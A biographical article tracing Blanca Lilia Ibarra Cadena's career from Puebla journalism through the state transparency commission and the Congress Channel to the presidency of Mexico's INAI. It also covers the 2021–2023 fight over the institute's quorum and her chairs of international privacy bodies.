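# Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena: from journalism in Puebla to the presidency of Mexico's INAI

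## Journalism, government communications and the Puebla transparency commission, to 2018

Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena is a Mexican journalist and public official. She worked for about 25 years in newspapers, radio and television in Puebla, a state east of Mexico City, then headed the state's transparency commission and later ran the Mexican Congress's television channel. In 2018 the Senate elected her to INAI, the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection. INAI was an autonomous federal body that enforced the public's right to see government records and people's rights over their personal data. She was its president from December 2020 to December 2023. INAI ceased to exist in March 2025.

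### Two rights and the bodies that enforced them

The Mexican constitution has required the state to guarantee "the right to information" since 1977, but for a generation citizens could do very little with that guarantee. Azuara Arai (2026) explains in *IFAI. Independencia sin autonomía constitucional* that the reform's drafters had political parties in mind, and that the Supreme Court at first read it the same way. The court did not recognise until 2000 that individuals hold the right against the state. Vicente Fox, who had promised a transparency law in his campaign, won the presidency that year, ending seven decades of one-party rule. Congress passed the law in 2002, drawing in part on a draft by the Grupo Oaxaca, a circle of academics and journalists. People could file information requests from 12 June 2003.

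The law also created an institute, IFAI, to hear complaints. The president appointed its five commissioners, and the Senate had thirty days to object. IFAI was part of the federal executive, and its orders applied only to that branch. Azuara Arai, who worked there between 2003 and 2014 and offers her article partly as a tribute to its commissioners, argues that it still acted independently. A constitutional reform in February 2014 removed the institute from the executive, extended its authority to Congress, the courts, political parties and unions, and renamed it INAI. Its decision-making body, the Plenary, had seven commissioners and needed five for a valid session. The commissioners elected one of themselves as president for a three-year term.

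An earlier amendment, of July 2007, set the basic rules for information requests at both federal and state level. The preamble to Congreso del Estado de Puebla's *Ley de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública* (2011), the state's transparency law, reproduces its text. All information an authority holds is public, and officials may withhold it only temporarily and for reasons of public interest set out in law. Requesters do not have to show an interest in the information or explain why they want it. If the office refuses, claims that the document does not exist, provides something else or never answers, the requester can file a review appeal with a specialised body, which can order the office to release the record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico’s transparency institute has revealed government corruption and wrongdoing. It’s now paralyzed* (2023), the online portal had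 received more than 8 million requests since 2016, and INAI had resolved more than 18,000 appeals in its latest fiscal year.

The same amendment protects private life and personal data, and gives people free access to their own data and the right to have errors corrected. A patient can use this right to get a copy of a medical file from a public hospital. Data protection can conflict with the right of access to government information, since government files are full of other people's names, addresses and illnesses. Officials usually resolve this by releasing a "public version", a copy with the restricted passages removed. INAI oversaw both rights, and on data protection it could also sanction private companies.

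States had their own transparency bodies alongside the federal one because the constitution does not reserve transparency legislation for the federal Congress. Jalisco and Sinaloa had transparency laws before the federation did, and Puebla's came into force in August 2004. An appeal for access to a contract signed by a federal ministry went to the federal institute, while an appeal for one signed by the governor of Puebla went to the state's Commission for Access to Public Information (CAIP).

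### From Puebla's newsrooms to government press offices

Mexico had no transparency institute when Ibarra was a reporter in the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times, she once asked a press secretary about a new immigration law and was told, "That information is only given to national outlets." The newspaper does not name the official or give a date, and the story presumably rests on her memory. When the newspaper interviewed her and two fellow commissioners in 2023, she used the story to explain why an institute like INAI mattered.

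The fullest outline of her journalism is a speaker's biography in *1er Congreso Internacional de Transparencia 2012* (2012), from a conference of ITEI, Jalisco's transparency institute. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so it probably lists what she thought worth mentioning. She spent 15 years at Televisa Puebla, the local arm of Mexico's largest broadcaster, presenting and producing news and opinion programmes. She presented a series called *Historias de Puebla* on SICOM, the state broadcaster. She also hosted political analysis on Grupo Acir stations and Radio Tribuna, and wrote for the newspaper *El Sol de Puebla*.

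She has a first degree in communication sciences and a master's in public administration from the Instituto de Administración Pública de Puebla. According to the biography, she also did master's-level studies in government at the state's public university, though it does not list a second master's degree, and took diploma courses in subjects including political marketing and transparency in public administration. She taught at the Puebla campus of the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university, and founded an association of women journalists and writers in the state. By 2012 she had received national awards from the Club de Periodistas de México, the press writers' union and the Club Primera Plana.

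Her book, published in 2008, collects seventy interviews with figures from Puebla's public life. Its title is uncertain. The 2012 biography gives it as *Expresiones, de lo público a lo privado* ("from the public to the private"), while OECD's *Blanca Lilia Ibarra*, a speaker's page from her years as INAI president, gives *Expresiones, entre lo público y lo privado* ("between the public and the private"). The earlier version is perhaps safer because it was recorded closer to publication. The OECD page also describes her as a columnist for *El Financiero*, *El Universal* and other outlets, so she continued writing for the press after becoming a regulator.

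At some point Ibarra moved from journalism to government communications. ITEI lists her as director general of social communication (head of the press office) for the Puebla state congress, and as director of communication with state media in the Presidency of the Republic, a job that dealt with news outlets outside Mexico City. She also chaired the transparency commission of the municipality of Puebla, the state capital.

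Neither the 2012 biography nor the World Bank's *Blanca Lilia Ibarra Cadena*, a profile from her time at INAI that repeats all three posts, gives years for them. The municipal commission post probably dates from after 2001, when the first Mexican transparency laws appeared. She must have left the presidential post before joining CAIP at the end of 2008, so she could have worked for Fox, his successor Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, or an earlier president.

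### Commissioner and president of CAIP

The Puebla congress elected her a full commissioner of CAIP on 11 December 2008. On 10 January 2011 she became its president by a unanimous vote, presumably of the commissioners.

She had joined a commission with a weak legal basis. The state congress had amended the 2004 law in July 2008 to bring it into line with the constitution. In *El Derecho de Acceso a la Información en Puebla*, the slides of a university lecture, Ibarra Cadena (2012) credits the amendment with cutting the time for answering a request to ten working days and allowing electronic appeals. But a panel convened by the Centro de Estudios Espinosa Yglesias, a Mexican think tank, gave the amended law 4.2 out of 10. By the end of 2011 a challenge to the law was also pending in the Supreme Court.

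The two accounts of that challenge differ on what kind of suit it was. The Congreso del Estado de Puebla called it an action of unconstitutionality, which asks the court to strike down a law. Ibarra called it a constitutional controversy in her slides, meaning a suit in which one public body accuses another of invading or blocking its powers. The substance of the challenge is clearer, because the legislators listed the points of the 2008 text that were "possibly unconstitutional": the legal definition of CAIP, its powers over the three branches of state government, the 217 municipalities and the autonomous bodies, and the deadlines for answers and appeals. Ibarra therefore spent her first two years on a commission whose authority over much of the state was in question.

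That changed in two steps. In October 2010, an amendment to the state constitution made CAIP autonomous. A short history by the Instituto de Transparencia del Estado de Puebla, CAIP's successor, dates the commission's creation to this amendment, though the congress had elected Ibarra to it almost two years earlier. The congress then passed a new transparency law on 31 December 2011. Rafael Moreno Valle had promised one in his 2010 campaign for governor, and a civic group, Actívate por Puebla, had pressed for it. CAIP sent the congress its own proposals on 9 February 2011, a month after Ibarra took the chair. According to the law's preamble, legislators adopted most of what the civic group had asked for and also drew on CAIP's proposals.

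The law put political parties under direct transparency duties for the first time and made CAIP the only body supervising compliance across the state. It also gave people fifteen working days to appeal, up from ten. An appeal then went through these steps:

- An appellant who filed electronically had five working days to confirm the appeal, in person if they lived where CAIP had its seat and otherwise by signed letter. Without that confirmation the appeal lapsed.
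- CAIP had three working days to decide whether to admit the case, and assigned it to one of the three commissioners.
- The public body had five working days to justify its answer and hand over its evidence. The appellant then had five to respond.
- The commissioners ruled within thirty working days, which they could extend by another thirty. They could throw the appeal out, close it because the information had arrived in the meantime, uphold the refusal or overturn it in whole or in part.
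- A public body that lost could not challenge the ruling, and had fifteen working days to report that it had complied.

The procedure favoured the citizen in requiring the commissioners to correct any mistakes in how the appellant had framed the complaint, and in letting them inspect the disputed documents themselves. But the confirmation step made appealing harder, because someone who had requested a document online had to confirm in person or by post before the case could begin.

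CAIP's main weakness was enforcement. If an office ignored a ruling, CAIP could demand compliance at the appellant's request and then refer the matter to the office's own comptroller, who alone could punish officials. Penalties went up to dismissal and a twelve-year ban from public service. In May 2016, after Ibarra's time there, the state partly addressed this weakness by turning CAIP into the Instituto de Transparencia del Estado de Puebla, which lists coercive measures and sanctions among the powers it gained then.

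The 2011 law set fairly demanding rules for appointing the three commissioners, but its rules on removal left their independence less secure. Candidates had to write an essay and appear at a hearing, a legislative committee drew up a shortlist of three, and the winner needed a qualified majority of the congress. Commissioners served six years and could not be re-elected. The presidency now went automatically to whoever had two years left to serve, instead of being decided by a vote as it had been when Ibarra became president. The governor could start proceedings to remove a commissioner, and the congress could complete the removal by qualified majority. The grounds included loosely defined ones, such as acts or omissions that harmed "the maximum diligence of the public service".

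The congress that elected Ibarra in 2008 had earlier employed her to run its press office. The 2011 law barred people who had held senior government posts in the previous two years, unless their work involved transparency. Without dates for her earlier jobs, it is unclear whether she would have met that rule had it existed when she was elected.

Evidence on how CAIP behaved in practice is thin. AMEDI (2017), a Mexican association that campaigns for the right to information, wrote that local and national organisations had repeatedly criticised Moreno Valle's government for resisting transparency. AMEDI was protesting the appointment of Josefina Buxadé Castelán to another transparency post. She had been a CAIP commissioner and a state legislator, and had then run transparency policy for Moreno Valle. Her career shows that people could move between the commission and the governments it supervised.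 But the criticism was of the governor's administration, so it does not establish whether CAIP, under Ibarra, stood up to that administration or went along with it.

A count of how often CAIP overturned refusals would go some way to answering that. The figures in Ibarra's lecture of October 2012 concern requests, which is a different thing. Public bodies in Puebla had received 5,726 of them by August, presumably since January:

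| Recipient | Requests |
|---|---|
| State executive | 3,291 |
| Municipalities | 1,108 |
| Autonomous bodies | 765 |
| State legislature | 315 |
| State judiciary | 247 |

The executive received well over half of the requests. The 217 municipalities received an average of about five each, so in much of the state hardly anyone can have been using the right.

The lecture is also the earliest extended statement of her own views on transparency. Ibarra Cadena described a crisis of confidence in public institutions, citing polls that included one in which Mexicans rated the church 8.2 out of 10 and federal deputies 5.4. She argued that accountability is impossible without transparency, though the two are not the same, and that access to information helps civil society groups make more precise demands of those in power. She also argued to officials that openness builds trust, restores the image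 of public servants and encourages investment, an argument that seems to reflect her experience running press offices. She ranked Puebla's new law among the five best in the country, though her slide gave no source for the ranking, and asked where the law would lead.

Data protection was a smaller part of this work. CAIP was responsible for it, and Ibarra spoke on a panel on the subject at the Jalisco conference on 29 November 2012. But Puebla still had no separate data protection law when the congress rewrote the transparency law. Legislators repealed the 2004 text but kept one chapter in force until they passed a data protection law.

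It is unclear when she left CAIP. The 2011 law let sitting commissioners finish the terms to which the congress had elected them, but did not specify how long those terms were. A six-year term, the length set for new commissioners, would have ended in about late 2014. She was still president in late November 2012, and her plan of work at the Congress Channel starts in 2015. She probably worked at the Federal Electoral Tribunal between those dates, since the 2012 biography does not mention that job. The 2011 law barred commissioners from any other employment except part-time teaching and research, so either her term at CAIP was shorter than six years or her time at the tribunal was brief.

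### The Electoral Tribunal and the Congress Channel

According to the World Bank profile, Ibarra directed the documentation centre of the Federal Electoral Tribunal, Mexico's highest court for election disputes. The profile lists the centre under the department that also handled information and transparency, but does not describe her work there.

Her next post, as director general of the Canal del Congreso (Congress Channel), is much better documented. The channel broadcasts the sessions and committee work of both federal chambers, and a joint committee of legislators oversees it. Ibarra worked to a plan for 2015 to 2019 and signed the channel's annual report for 2017. The report reads like a manager's account of her own year, which it is, but it is specific enough to be useful.

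The channel's legal standing took up much of 2017. To keep its public broadcasting concession, the channel had to show the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) that it had editorial independence, control over its finances, a way for citizens to take part and clear transparency rules. The IFT records that Ibarra and the senator who chaired the joint committee filed the papers on 2 and 23 February. On 23 February, the lower house also approved the channel's new rules, which provided for an audience ombudsman and adapted its citizen council to the IFT's requirements.

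She was also trying to end the channel's reliance on rented transmission facilities. In 2017 it paid Televisión Metropolitana, the company behind the public Canal 22, about 9.1 million pesos to reach over-the-air viewers in the Valley of Mexico. Ibarra's team contracted for its own transmitter on the Cerro del Chiquihuite, a hill on the edge of the capital, for 29.9 million pesos including supervision, or a little over three years' rent. The builder missed the 31 December deadline. It had asked for 21 extra days, and the channel allowed 15 because of the 19 September earthquake, with penalties after that.

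The report puts spending at 48.0 million pesos through the Chamber of Deputies and 51.4 million through the Senate, but gives a total of 140.0 million, about 40 million more than the two combined.

In May 2017 Mexico's association of educational and cultural broadcasters elected Ibarra its president, the first time the Congress Channel had led it. In November the channel's documentary series on the centenary of the 1917 constitution won a national communication prize. The channel was also developing a phone application to alert users when a legislator they followed took the floor. Ibarra presented the channel to legislators from across the Americas in Medellín, Colombia, that November. In her slides, *Prácticas parlamentarias para facilitar el cubrimiento mediático de los asuntos legislativos* (Ibarra Cadena, 2017), she tied its work to "open parliament", the idea that legislatures should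 let citizens follow and take part in what they do.

One project came directly from her years at CAIP. In 2017 the channel opened a transparency section on its website, with its budget, staff structure, rules and a directory of managers, some of it as open data, along with recordings of legislative sessions in date order. The transparency law did not cover the channel, so Ibarra presented the section as voluntary in the report's introduction. But broadcasting law required public concession holders to have clear rules on transparency, so the channel was under some obligation to be open. The same report lists "a transparency section" among that year's changes to the channel's own rules, though it is unclear whether this means a chapter of the rules or the page on the website. Publishing budgets and session videos in a form people could search and reuse seems to have been her and her team's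 choice.

On 26 January 2018 she reviewed the year's work with the citizen council. She reported on the transmitter's start of operations, among other items, according to the minutes of the Canal del Congreso. She left before the end of the plan, which ran to 2019, because the Senate elected her to INAI later in 2018.

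## INAI commissioner and president: the dispute with the federal government, 2018–2023

### The Senate's choice in 2018

Two of INAI's seven seats became vacant in spring 2018. One of the departing commissioners, Ximena Puente, was already running for Congress with the PRI, the party then in government. To fill a seat, the Senate had to consult the public and then appoint a commissioner by a two-thirds vote of the senators present. The president of the republic had ten working days to object.

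A civil-society panel was to assess the candidates, but two members withdrew: Edna Jaime of the think tank México Evalúa, and Pedro Salazar, then director of the legal research institute at the National Autonomous University (UNAM). An unsigned political column in El Universal, *Concern over man-handling the INAI*, reported that there were 34 candidates and that the two had left to avoid legitimising a process that included party sympathisers. It also listed the parties' supposed favourites. It said Ibarra was "supported by the PRI", Gustavo Parra belonged to the conservative PAN, and Norma Julieta del Río and Javier Castillo belonged to the left-wing PRD. The column attributes all this to unnamed sources and includes no reply from Ibarra.

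The assessment went ahead. The panel examined 32 candidates and found 11 suitable for a seven-year term, according to a report in the newspaper *Reforma* summarised in a press digest by Querétaro's state electoral institute (IEEQ, 2018). Ibarra and del Río were among the 11.

The Senate chose Ibarra and Carlos Alberto Bonnin Erales, apparently on 26 April. In a headline the next day, *Reforma* accused the PRI of imposing a crony INAI. The article described both appointees as unconditional loyalists who had been Senate employees until the day before. The summary of the article in the following day's IEEQ (2018) digest includes no vote count and no response from either appointee.

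The PRI could plausibly have backed her, since the column named her before the vote and *Reforma* made the same claim afterwards. But neither account offers any evidence beyond her employment, and *Reforma* was imprecise even about that, because the Congress Channel answered to both chambers. "Imposed" is also hard to reconcile with the two-thirds rule. That same week the PRI and its allies passed a disputed law on government advertising by 60 votes to 46, well short of two thirds. Unless attendance was very different for the INAI vote, some opposition senators must have supported her too, perhaps as part of a wider bargain.

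Bonnin died that November after falling from the fifth floor of INAI's headquarters. Prosecutors found that the fall was an accident. INAI first said he had died of a heart attack and acknowledged the fall a day later, according to Reforma's *Muere por caída comisionado del INAI* (2018).

### A case about human trafficking

Much of a commissioner's work consisted of review appeals. Each appeal went to one commissioner, who studied it and proposed a ruling for the Plenary to vote on. An undated Portal Político report describes one of Ibarra's proposals, probably from 2018 or 2019.

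Someone had sent Mexico City's prosecution service a six-part request about its human trafficking unit. The requester wanted to know the unit's total budget since its creation and how much it spent each year on prevention, prosecution and help for victims. The request also covered the number and location of the unit's operations against sexual exploitation, and the victims it had assisted between 2007 and 2017. Finally, the requester asked about property that courts had confiscated in trafficking cases, including how much had become shelters or gone to victims.

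The prosecution service supplied some data on the victims, such as their age range, sex and nationality. It answered the budget question only by citing the relevant laws. It did not say where the operations had taken place or explain why it lacked that information. It referred the question about confiscated property to another city office. It had also failed to pass the request to all the units that might hold the records.

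Ibarra proposed modifying the answer by ordering the service to search again, this time in the right units. This remedy is modest and common in transparency law, because a regulator cannot order an office to release a document before establishing that it exists. She argued that access to information also served other rights, including victims' rights to the truth and to reparation. Portal Político does not report how the Plenary voted.

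The capital had its own transparency body, so INAI had presumably taken over the appeal, as the constitution allowed in important cases.

### President of INAI, and the plan to absorb it

Ibarra's colleagues elected her president in December 2020. The OECD profile gives the month but no vote count, so her level of support is unclear. The president chaired the Plenary, spoke for the institute and cast the deciding vote in a tie, but otherwise had one vote like the other commissioners.

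Within weeks, in January 2021, Andrés Manuel López Obrador put the institute's survival in question by announcing that he intended to move INAI and other autonomous bodies, such as the telecommunications regulator, into federal ministries. López Obrador, president of Mexico since December 2018 and founder of the governing party, Morena, complained that INAI cost too much and achieved too little. According to Mexico News Daily, critics widely denounced the plan as a way to concentrate power in the executive, and he did not carry it out.

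Ibarra answered on 23 February 2021, when she presented the institute's annual report to the Senate in an online session. According to INAI's press release, *Democracia, incompatible con instituciones públicas cerradas ante el derecho a saber* (2021), she called the institute a technical body with no partisan interests. She said that it acted as a check on power, so its functions could not be delegated, citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. She also said INAI was "not an adversary" and asked politicians to leave "disqualifications and stigmatisation" behind. She conceded that the institute had weaknesses to correct.

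Her answer on usefulness was mostly a list of figures for October 2019 to September 2020, before she became president:

| Activity | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for public information | over 237,000 |
| Requests concerning personal data | over 45,000 |
| Information appeals decided | 14,941 |
| Personal data appeals decided | 1,900 |
| Fines on private companies | 56.8 million pesos |

The Plenary decided roughly one information appeal for every sixteen requests. Ibarra added that in the great majority of its rulings it had ordered the authority to act. That is her best evidence, because it suggests that offices often answered badly and needed someone to correct them. But the figures don't show how many people got what they asked for, or whether the documents exposed any corruption, so they are only a partial answer to López Obrador's complaint.

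In remarks that Central Municipal reported during her presidency, Ibarra also addressed the suggestion that the Ministry of Public Administration (SFP) or the federal audit office could take over INAI's work. She said that abolishing INAI would be a step backwards for human rights and would breach the principle of progressivity, under which a state should not reduce the protection it already gives to a right.

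Ibarra had the stronger argument on this point, even if the institute could have been cheaper. The weak point in her argument is that IFAI had arguably acted independently from inside the executive, but IFAI had its own commissioners, whereas the SFP's head sat in the president's cabinet. Under López Obrador's plan, a citizen refused a document by one ministry might have had to appeal to another, and it is hard to see how a ministry could have given orders to Congress or the courts.

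After the plan lapsed, López Obrador and other senior officials attacked the institute again. Ibarra replied on Twitter that access to information and data protection were "achievements of citizens" that the country should strengthen.

### Three empty seats

INAI needed five of its seven commissioners for a quorum, so three unfilled vacancies were enough to stop it working without the government having to abolish it.

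In 2014 the Senate appointed the first commissioners for staggered terms, so everyone involved knew years in advance when each would leave. Óscar Guerra Ford and Rosendoevgueni Monterrey Chepov were to leave on 31 March 2022, and Francisco Javier Acuña Llamas a year later. The law let the Senate start looking for a replacement sixty days before a term ended. INAI's later lawsuit, *Demanda de Controversia Constitucional* (2023), records that on 8 February 2022 Ibarra formally notified the Senate of the first two departures.

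The Senate began promptly, issuing a call for candidates on 2 March. A citizens' council helped to evaluate them, and two committees approved a list on 1 April, the day after the seats became vacant. The list then went to the Junta de Coordinación Política, the committee of party leaders that decides which names reach the full Senate, and stayed there for eleven months. The Supreme Court counted 342 days for this step, according to SCJN's *Versión Taquigráfica de la Sesión Pública Ordinaria del Pleno* (2023), the transcript of its session of 2 October 2023, but the dates in other documents give 334 days.

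INAI had only the five members it needed to meet. On 11 November 2022, its advisory council filed an amparo, a suit against a violation of constitutional rights, in a federal court. The judge repeatedly ordered the Senate and its leaders to make the appointments, and they responded with 16 appeals, according to *Amicus Curiae* (2023), a brief that the free-expression group Artículo 19 and other organisations submitted to the Supreme Court.

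Ibarra sent a second notice on 27 January 2023, this time about Acuña's departure. The Senate opened the process for his seat on 22 February, without a citizens' council or public interviews. On 1 March it finally appointed Rafael Luna Alviso and Ana Yadira Alarcón Márquez to the two older vacancies. López Obrador vetoed both appointments on 15 March, when there was little chance left of avoiding a crisis.

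Under the constitution, the Senate could respond to a veto by making a new appointment with the votes of three fifths of those present, and if the president objected again, a further three-fifths vote was final. But Alarcón challenged the veto of her appointment in court and won an order that barred the Senate from naming anyone else to her seat while her case continued. Her suit may have been justified, but it left one fewer seat that the Senate could fill to restore INAI's quorum.

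On the day of the veto, INAI's commissioners instructed the institute's legal director, Gonzalo Sánchez de Tagle, to sue the Senate. He filed a constitutional controversy on 27 March, four days before Acuña's term ended. Because INAI still had its quorum, he had to argue that its paralysis was certain to happen. He also asked for an interim order that would let the remaining commissioners meet. The decision to sue belonged to the whole Plenary, and Ibarra was one of its five members.

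From 1 April there were four commissioners: Ibarra, del Río, Adrián Alcalá Méndez and Josefina Román Vergara. They could no longer decide appeals. Requests still came in and staff kept the online portal running, but when an office refused a request, nobody could overrule it. The backlog grew to about 7,000 cases and later to more than 8,000, around half a year's work at the institute's normal pace.

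### The failed deal of April 2023

One appointment would have restored the quorum, and in late April the Senate's parties agreed to make it. The UN human rights office in Mexico (OACNUDH) had written to the Senate's leaders on 20 April (*Designación de comisionadas/os del INAI*, 2023), and Ibarra appealed publicly on 23 April. But the nomination failed when it came to a vote that week.

An opinion column in the press file of the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, quotes a complaint that 67 votes against the nominee could not be a coincidence and that someone had organised a boycott. The columnist blamed senators loyal to López Obrador and Claudia Sheinbaum, then a contender to succeed him. The column is openly partisan, but 67 votes against a nominee the parties had already agreed on suggest coordination.

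PAN senators then occupied the rostrum and refused to let the Senate take up other business. Senators from the governing bloc tried to pull them down and take their banner, according to Palco Quintanarroense's *Toman senadores del PAN tribuna del Senado luego de que Morena bloqueó*. With the session about to end, Mexico News Daily's *Scuffle erupts in Senate after key INAI vote deal falls apart* warned that the Plenary would remain inactive over the long summer recess unless the Senate acted on the last day or called an extra session.

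A compromise briefly seemed possible. Vocero reported new talks on the appointments. It also reported that the Senate's president, Alejandro Armenta, had withdrawn without explanation his bill to abolish INAI and give its work to the SFP. The talks produced no appointment.

It is harder to say whether the government's allies meant to disable INAI from the start. The Senate was slow to make appointments to many bodies. Artículo 19 counted a hundred overdue in 2023, including 39 in state electoral tribunals, and read the pattern as a deliberate weakening of institutions. A deadlock among party leaders explains the first year of delay about as well, but that explanation looks much weaker by the end of April 2023, after the double veto, the bill and the collapsed vote.

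### The Supreme Court steps in

Justice Loretta Ortiz Ahlf refused the request for an interim order in April, according to an *Animal Político* report in a press digest by CEDE (2023), a university research centre. INAI appealed on 2 May.

The full court took up the main case on 13 July, with eleven justices present, according to SCJN's *Sesión Pública Núm. 76* (2023). The majority rejected Ortiz's draft ruling against INAI. In the debate, they took the view that the Senate had failed in its duty, but the court took no final vote and passed the case to Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara Carrancá for a new draft. Artículo 19 describes the outcome as a decision by eight justices against the Senate. Later that summer the court allowed INAI's appeal over the interim order, so the four commissioners could meet again and start on the backlog.

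The court issued its final ruling on 2 October 2023, by eight votes to two, with Ortiz and Yasmín Esquivel Mossa dissenting. The main difficulty was that the law set no deadline for replacing a commissioner whose term had ended. González Alcántara drew on a 2022 ruling about the competition regulator, in which the court had held that an authority with a duty to appoint must do so within a reasonable time. He proposed four criteria for a reasonable time: the date the new term should begin, the deadlines in comparable rules, how long the Senate had taken in the past, and any exceptional circumstances.

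The law gave the Senate sixty days to replace a commissioner who left early. Its slowest previous appointment, in 2020, had taken 227 days, but the pandemic caused most of that delay, and the Senate finished within sixty days of resuming the process. By October 2023, former commissioner Monterrey's seat had been empty for 550 days with no comparable excuse.

Justice Luis María Aguilar Morales agreed with the result but objected to judging the delay against the Senate's own record, since earlier delays might also have been unconstitutional. He argued more simply that the constitution requires seven commissioners, so the Senate should have a successor ready when a term ends. This reasoning seems sounder, because under the four-part test a legislature that is always late could make its delays look normal.

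Justice Alberto Pérez Dayán supported the ruling for only one of the three seats. He pointed out that a court order blocked one appointment and that another vacancy did not yet exist when INAI sued. The majority ruled on all three but ordered the Senate to act on only two:

| Outgoing commissioner | Term ended | Senate's appointment | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey Chepov | 31 March 2022 | Luna Alviso, vetoed | Senate must vote during the current session |
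| Guerra Ford | 31 March 2022 | Alarcón Márquez, vetoed | Frozen by Alarcón's lawsuit |
| Acuña Llamas | 31 March 2023 | None | Senate must vote during the current session |

The justices argued at some length over whether to "order" or "exhort" the Senate to make the appointments. Esquivel wanted "exhort", out of respect for the separation of powers, while the draft used both "order" and a Spanish word that can imply a threat. They settled on "order". They also deleted a phrase that made the appointments conditional on reaching the required majority, after Justice Javier Laynez Potisek noted that the Senate could extend its sittings until it reached one. The court could order senators to vote, but it had no obvious way to make two thirds or three fifths of them agree on a name.

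More usefully for INAI, the ruling let it keep meeting with fewer than five commissioners until the Senate filled the seats. The court required all serving commissioners to attend, so any one of them could stop a session by staying away. It also confirmed that they could decide by simple majority, with the president breaking ties. This gave Ibarra more weight on a Plenary of four than on one of seven, since she and one colleague could now carry a decision against the other two.

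She held that position for a little over two months. When her term as president ended in December 2023, INAI still had four commissioners.

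## International posts and views on data protection and artificial intelligence

INAI led two worldwide associations of regulators, with Ibarra as chair of both, while Mexico's government and Senate were disputing the institute's future. These were the International Conference of Information Commissioners (ICIC), whose members enforce access to public information, and the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), whose members are data protection authorities. Ibarra also presided over the Network for Transparency and Access to Information (RTA), whose members are mostly Latin American transparency authorities.

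### Three international posts

A governance working group ran the ICIC until 2021, when the members elected an executive committee for the first time. According to ICIC (2021), voting closed on 6 May, 70% of the members took part, and they unanimously chose Ibarra "and colleagues" at INAI for the chair. She probably ran unopposed. INAI also took on the secretariat. The new committee, with members from Albania, Bermuda, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, South Africa and the United States, began work after the annual conference of 23–24 June.

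The GPA elected her chair in October 2021 to succeed Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, who had completed a three-year term. She led an executive committee that in 2022 included the heads of the Australian, Argentine, German and Turkish authorities, according to the State of Mexico's transparency institute (Infoem, 2022).

Neither chair could give orders to another country's regulator, and GPA resolutions are not binding. Ibarra Cadena (2022) acknowledged this limit in *The Right to Privacy and Personal Data*, an article she signed as GPA chair, writing that commissioners have no legislative powers but can encourage lawmakers to agree on common standards. In practice, the chair's influence came from speaking for the members and choosing subjects for discussion. In 2023, INAI used the post to start the GPA Dialogues, a series of online talks with outside experts. At the first,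 on 6 March, Ibarra's fellow commissioner Josefina Román called for measures to prevent privacy violations that affect women and LGBTIQ+ people, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Urgent to Promote Measures to Eradicate Violations of the Right to Privacy* (2023).

The end dates of these posts are harder to establish. The World Bank profile lists all three but gives no end dates, and no start date for the RTA post. The ICIC and RTA posts probably came with her position as head of INAI, in which case she would have left them around December 2023.

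Román later took over the GPA chair, so it stayed with INAI. The handover was probably in late 2023, because the assembly met in Bermuda that October, two years after electing Ibarra, and her INAI presidency ended in December. But Denham had served three years, so it could have been in 2024. Román was the outgoing chair by 17 December 2024, when the GPA chose Ventsislav Karadjov of Bulgaria as interim chair because Mexico was dissolving INAI, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA elects Bulgarian Commission as Interim Chair*.

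### The 2021 assembly and later resolutions

INAI had won the right to host the GPA's 43rd annual meeting in Mexico City, but the pandemic forced it online. It ran from 18 to 21 October 2021, with two days open to outside participants and two for members and observers. INAI chose the theme "Privacy and data protection: A human-centered approach".

Denham, still chair at the time, explained the theme in her opening speech with three examples. She said regulators should ask whether AI meant to improve healthcare treats people's information fairly, whether a contact-tracing app is transparent, and whether facial recognition is proportionate, meaning that the gain in security justifies the intrusion. The programme also had a session on the limits of AI and of internet-connected devices. The conference's memory book (Global Privacy Assembly, 2022) lists Román and the American privacy advocate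 Marc Rotenberg as contributors to that session.

In the closed session, the members adopted three resolutions on policy:

- **Data sharing for the public good.** This subject had become pressing during the pandemic, when governments wanted health and travel data.
- **Children's digital rights.** The French and Italian authorities proposed this resolution and 21 others co-sponsored it. It sought better digital education for children, protection against commercial use of their data, and a ban on practices designed to manipulate them.
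- **Government access to data.** This resolution set out principles for access to personal data for national security and public safety.

The Global Privacy Assembly also announced a fourth resolution, on its own future, and reported that more than 90 members and observers attended. Its *Newsletter* (2022) for February gave a figure of more than 150 member authorities, which is hard to believe because the organisation had only a little over 130 members and observers in total.

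The members also set three priorities for 2021–2023: consistently high standards of data protection as more of life moved online, a stronger GPA voice in digital policy, and more help for members to learn from one another. They had agreed on this programme before Ibarra became chair, so it reflects their wishes more than her own.

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) adopted its main resolution on facial recognition from Ibarra's time as chair in October 2022, at a meeting in Istanbul with 657 participants in person and online. According to the February 2023 issue of the GPA's *Newsletter* (2023), the resolution recognised that facial recognition could benefit public security, and it set principles for using the technology appropriately. Members also adopted resolutions on cybersecurity and on a secretariat funded by membership fees. The GPA's working groups had already committed to continuing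 work on facial recognition under the 2021–2023 plan. Ibarra was due to give one of the opening speeches in Istanbul, according to Daily Sabah, but there is no sign that she drafted the principles.

In October 2023, at or near the end of her time as chair, members adopted a resolution in Bermuda on generative AI, which produces text or images. Her part in the resolution is unknown.

### The register of mobile-phone users

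INAI had more power at home, where it could challenge laws in the Supreme Court. In April 2021 Congress created a national register of mobile-phone users, which would have required customers to hand over biometric data, such as fingerprints, to have a phone line. Supporters presented it as a way to fight kidnapping and extortion. INAI and a group of senators each filed an action of unconstitutionality. In April 2022 the court struck the register down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

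The ruling stopped the government from building a database of tens of millions of people, something no GPA resolution could have done. Ibarra was president throughout the case, but the suit represented the institute's position and is weak evidence of her own reasoning.

### Her own statements on data protection

Her earliest detailed statement on data protection as an INAI commissioner is a lecture marking Data Protection Day on 28 January 2019. She gave it at a local legislature, ten years after data protection became a separate constitutional right. Portal Político (2019) reported that she cited 165,000 computer security incidents recorded by the federal cyber police between 2010 and 2017, with identity theft and the spread of pornography among the main types. She argued that a new digital generation was putting itself at risk by sharing so much online, and that Mexico needed stronger data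 protection institutions.

Most of her other figures described the scale of social media. Facebook had about 2.27 billion users, who posted more than 510,000 comments and 136,000 photographs a minute. These numbers measure how much information people disclose, but not how often others misuse it. The police figure comes closer to measuring harm. It averages only about 20,000 incidents a year, though many victims presumably never reported theirs.

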